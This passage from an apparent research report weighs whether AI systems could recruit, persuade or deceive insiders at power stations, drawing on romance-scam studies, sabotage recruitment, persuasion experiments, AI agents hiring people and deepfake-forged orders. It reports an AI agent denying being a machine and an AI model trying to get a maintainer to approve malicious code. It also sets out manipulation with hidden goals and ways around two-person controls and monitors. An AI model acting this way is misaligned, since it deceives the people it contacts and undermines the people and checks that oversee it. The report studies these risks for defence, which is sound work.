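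### Deterrence and early help

ODNI admits that neither continuous evaluation nor any other measure is guaranteed to stop a malicious insider. Defenders of continuous evaluation rely partly on deterrence. An employee who knows that officials will see an arrest or a suspicious deposit may decide that a bribe is not worth the risk. Hanssen told investigators after his arrest that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was great. This claim was self-serving, but his searches for his own name show that he did worry about being caught.

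Nobody can count the bribes that monitoring has deterred. Deterrence depends on what employees believe about the system, and would weaken if they learned that alerts often go unreviewed for weeks. Monitoring does not deter an employee who fears a recruiter more than losing a job.

The argument for early help is stronger because officials can use credit checks to look for debt, which is common and well documented, instead of trying to catch a bribe, which is rare and deliberately hidden. DCSA says it can work with employees to resolve a concern before it grows. Falling behind on a mortgage may trigger an alert months before anyone offers the employee money, and financial counseling or a payment plan could make a later offer less tempting.

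Employees will accept such help only if admitting a problem does not usually end their careers. They have some reason for optimism, since the director of the Pentagon's clearance hearings office told the March 2026 meeting that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end in the employee's favor. But help with debts will not stop someone who takes a bribe out of greed, and it would not have protected the Northern Bank officials. In such cases a site has to rely on controls over the act itself, such as a second person at the valve, which can work even if nobody has discovered the motive.

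## Can a stranger win over an insider from a distance?

Spy services have traditionally sent an officer to meet a promising recruit. An AI would have to win the recruit over through messages and calls. People hand over their savings, reveal secrets and commit arson for strangers they have never met, but most of them are easier to reach than a screened operator at a power station.

### How romance scams build trust

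In a romance-baiting scam, often called pig-butchering, a stranger makes contact online, becomes a friend or romantic partner over weeks or months, and then recommends a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to do it, and five people the scams had targeted.

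The workers quickly dropped anyone who seemed poor, skeptical or slow to reply, and concentrated on people who seemed lonely and eager to talk. At one operation in Myanmar, 87 percent of the about 300 staff made first contact or built trust. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $929 million to confidence and romance fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. A scam that begins as a romance and ends in a fake investment could be counted in either category, so neither figure measures romance-baiting alone. Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* reports that many victims never tell the FBI.

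Many people of working age lose money to internet crime. Across all types of internet crime, people in their 30s and 40s reported losing $4.6 billion, compared with $7.7 billion for people aged 60 and over, according to AARP, an American organization for older people. Older people often have more savings to lose, so the difference does not show that they are easier to fool.

Victims often recognize the warning signs only after the scam has come to light. Fraudsters let them make small profits at first and even withdraw some of the money. Victims therefore weigh a warning from a bank or a relative against weeks of kindness and what looks like proof that the profits are real. To believe the warning, they would also have to accept that they have lost both the money and the friend.

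### An AI in the scammer's place

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build this kind of trust. They asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to exchange text messages with two strangers for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One stranger was a person the researchers had trained for six hours, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The volunteers thought both were human. Both strangers followed a plan based on real scams, although the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

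Of the 22 people who finished, 46 percent installed the app for the AI and 18 percent did so for the human. They also gave the AI higher scores on standard measures of trust (*p* = 0.007) and sent it at least 70 percent of their messages. A few briefly suspected that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them decided they were not. One asked directly and, after the AI denied it, was more convinced than before that it was human.

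The difference in compliance is less certain than the percentages suggest because it rests on ten people against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, and one may have been more appealing. A professional fraudster would also have had far more practice than the human partners. Because the volunteers had agreed to chat, the experiment does not measure how often a stranger would get a reply from someone free to ignore the message.

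The experiment may also understate what AI can do, since both models are now old and real scams last much longer than a week. Installing an app is a small favor compared with damaging a turbine, but putting unapproved software on a work device at a plant could itself be a serious breach.

Criminals already use AI for part of this work. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward said staff used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and bosses left the final request for money to their most skilled people.

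Victims rarely mention AI when they report a romance scam. According to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, FBI complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893.3 million of losses in 2025. Only about $19 million of this came from confidence and romance scams, or around 2 percent of all reported losses from such scams. The true share could be much higher, because victims who never learn that their partner was an AI cannot report it.

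Automatic filters may not help much while the stranger is still building trust. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 artificial romance-scam conversations, and the tools correctly identified none of them. The messages were friendly, and none looked harmful on its own. An employer who scanned staff messages for threats or offers of money would have the same problem.

### Cleared employees

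People with security clearances can also fall for a stranger online. David Slater, a retired Army lieutenant colonel with a Top Secret clearance, worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. He attended classified briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine, and between February and April 2022 he passed secrets to someone who claimed to be a woman on a foreign dating site.

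Slater's messages covered Russian military targets and capabilities and the travel plans of American officials, according to Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*. The Military.com article *‘My Secret Informant Love’* (2025) takes its title from his correspondent's pet name for him, and the word "informant" should have warned him. He pleaded guilty in July 2025, and that October a court sentenced him to 70 months in prison and fined him $25,000, as AP's *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025) reported.

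Neither defense described in this report was well suited to stopping Slater. A search for suspicious payments would not catch someone who acts out of affection. Two-person control can protect a weapon or a valve, but it cannot stop an employee from typing out a briefing from memory at home.

The FBI arrested Slater in March 2024, almost two years after the messages ended. Officials may have acted against him much sooner, because the U.S. Justice Department says he held his clearance only until about April 2022, the month the messages ended. His case shows that a stranger can win over someone with a high clearance, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how many people the same correspondent approached.

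Other recruiters approach people through their careers. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean working for Chinese intelligence, used a professional networking site to find Americans with access to sensitive information. He paid some of them to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia, and passed the reports to the Chinese government. He pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020.

A false employer can also get work from people who don't know whom they are helping. In October 2026 The Record reported that OpenAI had found that Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America with local staff who apparently did not know its purpose. An engineer paid to write a report on pumps could be just as unaware of whom the report was for.

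### Strangers hired for sabotage

On March 20, 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that British investigators found the three did not know they were working for Russia. Dylan Earl, who organized the attack, was in contact with Wagner, a Russian paramilitary group, over the messaging app Telegram. His handlers reportedly cut his £9,000 fee because he had not waited for their final approval (The Moscow Times, 2026).

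The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and the think tank Globsec counted 151 such incidents linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) examines the 172 people known to have taken part. About 95 percent had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive, and most of the 26 committed Kremlin supporters were also willing to accept it.

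The pay is often low. About half of the 172 traveled from another country to do the job, and most of those who traveled received only a few hundred euros. RUSI's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026) quotes a researcher who said Russian recruiters have "almost a pricing menu".

Recruits carried out 89 of the 110 plots that researchers had identified by July 2025, and the authorities foiled the other 21, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. This does not mean that four in five recruits can complete a difficult act of sabotage, because the incidents include vandalism, and a recruit who takes the money and does nothing may never be noticed. The number of attacks is also uncertain, since Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified the people responsible.

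The recruiters do not seem very selective. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), journalists posed as a young Estonian looking for work and answered an advertisement on Telegram. The recruiter wanted him to suggest his own targets. An Estonian security expert called the method "trash fishing" because it rarely succeeds but costs almost nothing.

About 90 percent of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, and friends played a large part in recruiting the youngest. This matters for two-person control because a recruiter may not have to win over both partners if the first may bring in the second. More than a third of the 145 low-level Russian agents in Schuurman (2026) had taken part in several operations.

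### Israelis recruited for Iran

Iran has used similar methods in Israel. Shalev (2026), writing in Hebrew for the news site Mako, reports that police arrested nearly 100 Israelis in two years on suspicion of working for Iran. They ranged in age from 13 to 72, and most seem to have wanted quick money. By October 2026, courts had sentenced only eight of them, the longest to 13 and a half years.

Payments have varied widely. One network of seven people reportedly received about $300,000 (Fox News, *Israeli police say Iran using WhatsApp, Facebook, blackmail to recruit spies*). Moti Maman, the 72-year-old, told interrogators that he did not know what he would have done if the Iranians had brought him a million dollars. "We are only human," he said (Crissy, 2026, *Iran’s Israeli spy network*).

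Iran has had little success with its larger plans. The Washington Institute documented at least 31 plots by Israeli recruits, who lit fires, sprayed graffiti and collected basic information on bases and officials. None led to a successful assassination or targeted attack. Israel's security service says it thwarted 120 Iranian espionage incidents in 2025 and that attempts to recruit Israelis rose by 400 percent that year (IBTimes UK, *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*).

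The success rate of these approaches is hard to estimate. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post cites security assessments that Iranian handlers may have approached as many as 1,000 Israelis, and says that more than 45 were implicated in the known plots. That would be about one in 20. But the 1,000 probably leaves out many people who deleted a message and forgot it, and the 45 leaves out anyone who was never caught.

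A December 2026 indictment shows how a false purpose can draw people into spying. Prosecutors say an acquaintance in Ukraine offered a 20-year-old student work that supposedly involved watching people suspected of theft or infidelity. The student brought in a soldier, who recruited two more men. The student's girlfriend also took part, and the student received $400 in cryptocurrency for one job, The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* reported.

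Some people refused when they understood what a task involved. The soldier asked a woman he knew in Eilat, who was not part of the group, to film part of the coast, but she recognized a naval base there and declined. The student and his girlfriend also allegedly refused a job after learning that it was at a military base. But recognizing the purpose did not stop every member of the group. When one of the men said that a request to photograph an airport was clearly Iranian espionage, another allegedly replied that they should ask for more money.

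### A few operators instead of millions

Fraudsters and Telegram recruiters can wait for whoever responds, but a recruiter who needs an insider at a particular power station has only a few dozen screened operators to try.

The Israeli cases partly support this distinction. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), summarizing an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, reports that there were at least 70 suspects. Nearly all came from poor or marginalized backgrounds, and none had access to classified information.

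There are exceptions, however. The people indicted included reservists and career officers, among them a soldier who served with the Iron Dome air defense system, police told Ynet (*Small jobs, quick cash*). In July 2026 prosecutors charged a man who had served in a classified army unit and said his Iranian contact had asked him to recruit another soldier (Cohen and Ben Kimon, 2026, *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran*). Screening may make such people rarer, but Slater passed a much stricter check than most plant operators face.

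The size of the pool makes a great difference. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would knowingly commit sabotage for a stranger. (Nobody knows the real figure.)

| People the recruiter can try | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million users of social media | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 200,000 operators at 5,000 plants | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 40 operators at one plant | 0.004 | 0.4% |

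The evidence from scams and hired arsonists comes from the situation in the top row and does not apply directly to a single plant. A recruiter who would accept any plant could still find about 20 willing operators.

Two-person control is valuable here because those 20 people would probably work at different plants. If each operator's willingness is independent of the others', the chance that both members of a given pair are willing is one in 100 million. Even with 780 possible pairs at each of the 5,000 plants, the chance that at least one plant has two willing operators is about 4 percent.

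That estimate assumes that nobody recruits a colleague, which the Russian and Israeli cases make doubtful. If each colleague had a 1 in 100 chance of agreeing and a willing operator asked all 39, the chance of finding a partner would be about 32 percent, and six or seven of the 20 would succeed. But asking 39 coworkers to help with sabotage would be extremely risky, since any of them could report it.

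Requests that hide their real purpose are a different problem because they can work on loyal operators. If one operator in ten would do a harmless-looking favor for a friendly stranger, the chance that at least one of 40 would agree is about 99 percent. Screening would hardly change this, because the operators who agreed would not think they were doing anything wrong.

The harm such a favor could do depends on what the stranger can hide. The London arsonists did not know who was paying them, but they knew they were burning down a warehouse. A trained operator would usually know what closing a valve or switching off an alarm does, and a second operator could notice if the first did not. A request for information is easier to disguise, since an operator may see no harm in telling a supposed consultant how a plant organizes its shifts.

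## How well can AI systems persuade and hire people?

Scammers and spy handlers already win people over online, so an AI recruiter would add most to the danger if it persuaded better than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. Some of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

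In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured each shift in opinion against a comparison group that chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

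| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, earned a bonus for each conversation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers estimated each person's persuasiveness separately in the first two experiments, and the best of the 275 people scored four points below the AI average.

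These results undercut Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would have little advantage over trained people at persuasion, though participants in these experiments lost nothing by changing their minds.

### Speed and volume

The AI won mainly by supplying more information faster. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the coaching, debaters studied their old conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterward but did not become significantly more persuasive.

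Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write short messages at human speed. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

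No person can write 300 words in a second, so these results suggest that an AI posing as a human would have to slow down and would lose much of its advantage. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. An AI that operators knowingly consult, such as a workplace assistant, would not need to slow down. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, which is mildly encouraging for trained operators who know their equipment.

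Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A recruiter would therefore have to keep renewing an operator's loyalty to hold it for a year, though not to get a single act the next day.

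### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

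In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked with an AI about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, they had to go to another website and give their name and email address. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat. It had much less effect on tedious work. People who could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

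The AI's success at changing opinions did not predict its success at getting signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to act. The AI increased action mainly among people who already supported the cause.

If that pattern holds for other acts, an AI would have more success with an operator who already resents the employer than with a contented one. Attending to grievances would then protect a site better than training staff to resist arguments. Wilkinson, the Koeberg bomber, opposed his government before anyone suggested the attack to him.

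### Manipulation and the laboratories' own tests

Persuasion can be honest, but manipulation gets around a person's judgment, for example with false promises or invented urgency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model for manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read information cards, and others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations and not to deceive anyone in others.

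In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when researchers had asked it to, and in 8.8 percent when they had not. The extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what participants believed or did, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes. A monitor that looks only for threatening or emotional language could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most.

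The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries. None of the three subjects resembles work in a control room, so the results are weak evidence of how operators would respond.

Companies have begun to include this risk in their safety procedures. Google DeepMind published some of its earlier results in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access) as a possible contributor to several kinds of harm. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), which cites the Anthropic report, argues that the subject has still received too little attention. Researchers who design controls on AI often assume the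 human overseer is reliable and don't treat that person as a target.

OpenAI has used two tests in which both sides are models. In one, described in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), a model playing a con artist tries to get money from another model. In the other, a model tries to make its partner say a secret word. Such tests are easy to repeat, but a model may not respond as a person would.

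AI models' refusals are a weak safeguard against their use for ordinary persuasion. In an August 2025 experiment on political persuasion, chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to every task, such as arguing against a minimum wage (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). These tasks were legitimate, so the result does not show that the chatbots would agree to recruit a saboteur.

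An AI has also tried to manipulate someone outside a persuasion experiment. Levy and colleagues report that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but human vigilance stopped it. A maintainer who reviews other people's code does much the same job as the second person under a two-person rule. This one failed attempt shows that such a check can work, but not how often it would.

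Specialists disagree about which situations are most dangerous. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to rank five imagined cases of AI persuading people at an AI company, and almost every case received every rank from most to least risky. Researchers who gave low risk estimates emphasized obstacles such as monitoring, while those who gave high estimates tended to assume that the AI would get past them.

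### Giving access and breaking rules

A decision about computer access is closer to an operator's work than a petition is. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people four tasks, including hiring someone and deciding which files a coding assistant could open. When the assistant had a hidden goal, such as access to the person's whole home folder, participants made the decision that served that goal 65.4 percent of the time. Every participant had an AI assistant, so that figure includes people who would have made the same decision without one.

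For some participants, a second AI read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation. This cut the success rate to 30.4 percent, even though the second AI was the weaker model. It also made people more wary of honest assistants, which persuaded them 8.6 percentage points less often. A utility could run such a monitor only on its own systems.

Giving the manipulative AI a profile of each person's personality and knowledge did not significantly help it. This agrees with an older political study in which, according to Akbulut and colleagues, personalization had only a small effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that the older study included 76,977 people. But a personality score is much less useful to a recruiter than knowing that an operator is about to lose their house.

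The participants in *LLM Wardens* did not know they were making a mistake. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) tested what people do when they know an instruction is dishonest. People told to cheat on someone else's behalf often refused and reported honestly, although they would have earned more by obeying. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, people followed such instructions 25 to 40 percent of the time, and AI models 58 to 98 percent.

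No AI was trying to persuade anyone in that experiment, and the stakes were small. Even so, most people refused a paid instruction to do something mildly wrong, which suggests that many more would refuse to wreck a turbine. The figures for AI models are a reason for caution about replacing one member of a two-person team with software, because the software might be less likely to refuse than the person it replaces.

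Three older experiments give some further hints, though the models and robots they used are now out of date:

- In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, from 2021, people obeyed a human coach more than a robot one when asked to continue a task they wanted to stop. Most still obeyed the robot, and military cadets were no more obedient than civilians.
- *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023) found that advice to lie made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a person. Telling them that an AI had written it made no difference, and advice to be honest did not make them more honest.
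- Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that AI beat people who were paid to persuade, including when the aim was to deceive. But participants followed its advice less often once they had seen that it was unreliable.

The last result suggests that a long campaign gives an operator more chances to catch the recruiter in a lie.

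None of these experiments asked anyone to risk a job or a prison sentence, and no ethics board would allow a realistic test. The rise of 19.7 percentage points in the petition results cannot simply be added to the share of operators who would commit sabotage, because that share starts close to zero.

One way to translate the result is to use odds. Suppose 30 percent of people would have signed a petition anyway (an invented baseline). A rise to 49.7 percent multiplies the odds of signing by about 2.3. If the same multiplier applied to the earlier example of one operator in 10,000 being willing to commit sabotage for a stranger, the figure would become about 2.3 in 10,000. The chance of finding a willing operator among 40 at one plant would still be below 1 percent.

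Across 5,000 such plants, however, the chance that at least one had two willing operators would rise from about 4 percent to 19 percent, since the multiplier applies to both members of a pair. The real multiplier for sabotage could be much smaller because people have far stronger reasons to refuse it. It could also be larger if the AI offered money or hid the purpose of the task.

### AI agents that hire people

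AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can already advertise paid work. The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets software post tasks and book people directly. In July the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

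Far fewer people have found work there. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings two weeks after the site opened. The median pay was $25 per worker. The listings offered 12,049 places, but the study's figures imply that requesters had filled only 0.8 to 2.4 percent of them.

About a third of the listings came through channels built for software. People can use these channels too, so this does not prove that an AI acted alone, but some accounts posted too quickly for someone typing by hand. One listing offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and gave the reason as "I need a body." Other listings asked for help with fraud or impersonation.

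A later count found fewer agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings at the end of May, 779 of which were real tasks. Only 72, from 20 account names, carried a label naming an agent or bot as the requester. Two rival sites were nearly empty. However, the labels are unreliable. In the February sample, the site marked 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including every one that had used a software channel.

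According to its profile at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, the company is running live trials in which agents hire workers and spend money, including at a laundromat managed by AI. The profile gives no results. According to JURIST, an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer, so a person or business normally provides the money.

This link to a person or business is one of the main obstacles for a misaligned AI. Banks generally have to identify their customers, so an agent that pays in dollars needs an account in somebody else's name, which could be a willing person's or a stolen one. An agent can avoid banks by paying in cryptocurrency, but only 13 of the 303 listings in February set their price in it. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) lists borrowed identities among the risks raised by an experiment with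 an autonomous agent called Cass.

RentAHuman holds the requester's payment in escrow until the work is done. This can reassure a worker who would not otherwise trust a stranger to pay. It also gives the company a record of the transaction and a chance to stop it.

YeckehZaare found that 30.9 percent of the site's tasks asked workers to prove their identity, while workers had no reliable way to learn who was hiring them. The site also did not appear to screen tasks in February. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, 51 of which were abusive. However, they tested the rules on listings they had already studied, and a careful requester could reword a task to avoid being flagged.

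Screening tasks one at a time also cannot stop a requester who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends filters that consider how tasks might combine. It notes that nobody has settled who is liable when an agent gives a worker unlawful instructions, and that the early findings about RentAHuman need to be replicated on other sites.

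Someone hired through such a site is still an outsider to a power station, and its fences, guards and escorts are meant to stop outsiders. The greater risk is that an AI trying to recruit an employee online hires someone to meet or phone the employee on its behalf. A plant's reporting rules should therefore cover approaches in person as well as online, and staff can check who a visitor works for by calling the employer on a number the plant already has.

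## Can an order be forged?

A forged order can work without a disloyal insider. If two honest operators both believe an instruction came from their manager, they will help each other carry it out, and there will be no bribe or grievance to detect.

### How a missile crew checks an order

A launch order to a Minuteman crew contains an authorization code. The two officers take a sealed authenticator from their double-locked safe and compare its code with the one in the message. Both must agree that the order is valid before they turn their keys.

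Perfectly imitating a general's voice would not help a forger here, because the officers check the code rather than the voice. A recording of the general would not contain the code, so the forger would have to guess it. If the code had eight random digits (a length chosen for illustration), a single guess would have a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.

A forger could also try to steal the code or persuade somebody to read it out, but the seal and the two locks make this harder.

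The weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, and later versions lock up after a few wrong entries. Some submarine launch keys are kept in a safe, and nobody on board knows the combination until it arrives with the launch order. A crew that believed a forged order would still be unable to open the safe.

These codes protect a weapon only if they stay secret. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that the Air Force kept the Minuteman launch codes at eight zeros until 1977 because it feared the real codes might not be available in a crisis. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile.

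### Harold Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for a Minuteman crew, asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The authenticator shows that an order is genuine, but not that it is lawful or that the person who gave it is sane. The president can order a nuclear launch without a second person's agreement.

The Air Force took Hering out of training and discharged him in 1975 for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". At his hearing, it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he needed to know because he was a human being. General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had attached his own conditions to obeying a launch order. Hering denies this and says he was always willing to follow orders.

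The Air Force's position has some merit, because deterrence depends on crews carrying out valid orders promptly, and an officer in an underground capsule has no good way to assess a president's state of mind. But Hering had identified a real limit of authentication, which also applies to power stations. If someone deceives a plant manager, the manager's instruction to the control room will still pass any test of who sent it.

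### Orders by telephone

Most workplaces have no sealed code to compare with an instruction, so people rely on the caller's voice, rank or manner. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues tested nurses' responses to such an instruction in a study published in 1966. A researcher calling himself Dr. Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. The nurses had never met Dr. Smith, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders.

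Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that 21 of the 22 nurses began to follow the caller's order before a hidden observer stopped them. The drug was a harmless placebo. Only one nurse questioned who the caller was. About half of the 21 said afterward that they had not noticed the excessive dose, and the others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Telephone orders were against the rules, but the staff had learned from everyday practice to ignore this.

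Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would have refused. This group was mostly students and came from a different hospital, so the two groups are not closely comparable. Still, a utility should not put much trust in operators saying in a survey that they would question a strange order.

Later studies found less obedience. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses using the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, and ordered an overdose of a familiar drug, Valium. The nurses were free to consult colleagues, and only two started preparing the dose. This is encouraging for control rooms, where operators know their equipment and usually have someone to ask. But Rank and Jacobson changed three conditions at once, so their study can't show how much access to colleagues helped.

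Colleagues do not always stop a wrong order. In a 2020 simulation, an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order to 48 pediatric emergency teams, and 24 followed it, even though every team had several trained people who could have objected. Simply Psychology describes this as the most trustworthy of the studies on whether staff follow an authority's orders, although no real patient was at risk.

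### Familiar voices and faces

Hofling's nurses obeyed a stranger, and AI now lets a stranger look and sound like someone the victim knows. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the employee sent the thieves about HK$200 million (about $25 million).

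In 2025 the FBI warned that impostors posing as senior US officials were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages, many of them to current or former officials. A later FBI warning, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, traces this activity back to 2023. The impostors chatted about a subject the target knew well and quickly moved the conversation to an encrypted app. Some then asked for money, personal documents or an introduction to someone else.

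The largest cases made public in 2026 involved company payments. In November, US prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of stealing about $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and their victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that police arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom and that extradition requests were pending. No court has yet tested the allegations.

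The scheme usually began with an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking an employee for help with a confidential deal. The group then used AI to imitate the executive's voice, and sometimes face, on a phone or video call. The fake executive referred the employee to an outside lawyer, played by a member of the group, who explained where to send the money.

Most targets probably did not pay. One victim, a bank in Rhode Island, lost about $2.68 million. If that was close to the average loss, $129 million would represent about 48 thefts. Even if the group had tried only 2,000 companies, that would be roughly one theft for every 40. A caller who can make thousands of attempts can profit at that rate.

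A single theft in Italy was almost as large. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) describes how Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message in February that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. The message asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using a clone of a senior lawyer's voice then confirmed the request. Molesini told his finance department to arrange the transfers, and €95 million left the bank.

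### Two approvers, one fake

Dual approval does little against a forgery if both approvers rely on the same call. In an invented example, a fake video call fools 30 percent of the employees who join it. If two approvers join the call and the second is fooled in 80 percent of the cases where the first is, the fake gets past both 24 percent of the time. Now suppose the second approver instead phones the executive on a number from the company directory, which makes the two approvers' mistakes much less correlated. If this check fails 5 percent of the time, the fake succeeds in only 1.5 percent of cases.

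Forgers have good reason to keep the second person away. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that one of the accused kept a handwritten script designed to convince victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. According to Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, the script included a reply for the fake lawyer to give if an employee asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement: the chief executive had expected the question, and the answer was "not yet". An employee who then talked to a colleague would feel they were going behind the chief executive's back.

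Brinsa also describes the group's failed attempt to take about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank. An employee believed the story and authorized a payment, but the bank's back office stopped it. The indictment does not give the back office's reason, so it is unclear which check worked. The case still shows the value of letting someone who was not on the call hold a payment that an authorized person has approved.

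The Fideuram theft was harder to stop this way because the finance department received a real order from the real chairman. If an employee had called Molesini back on his own number, he would have confirmed it. Stopping the theft required tracing the request to its supposed origin, the parent company's chief executive. The case shows the gap Hering had pointed out in a commercial setting, because the order was authentic but the reason for it was false.

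### Checks the caller cannot supply

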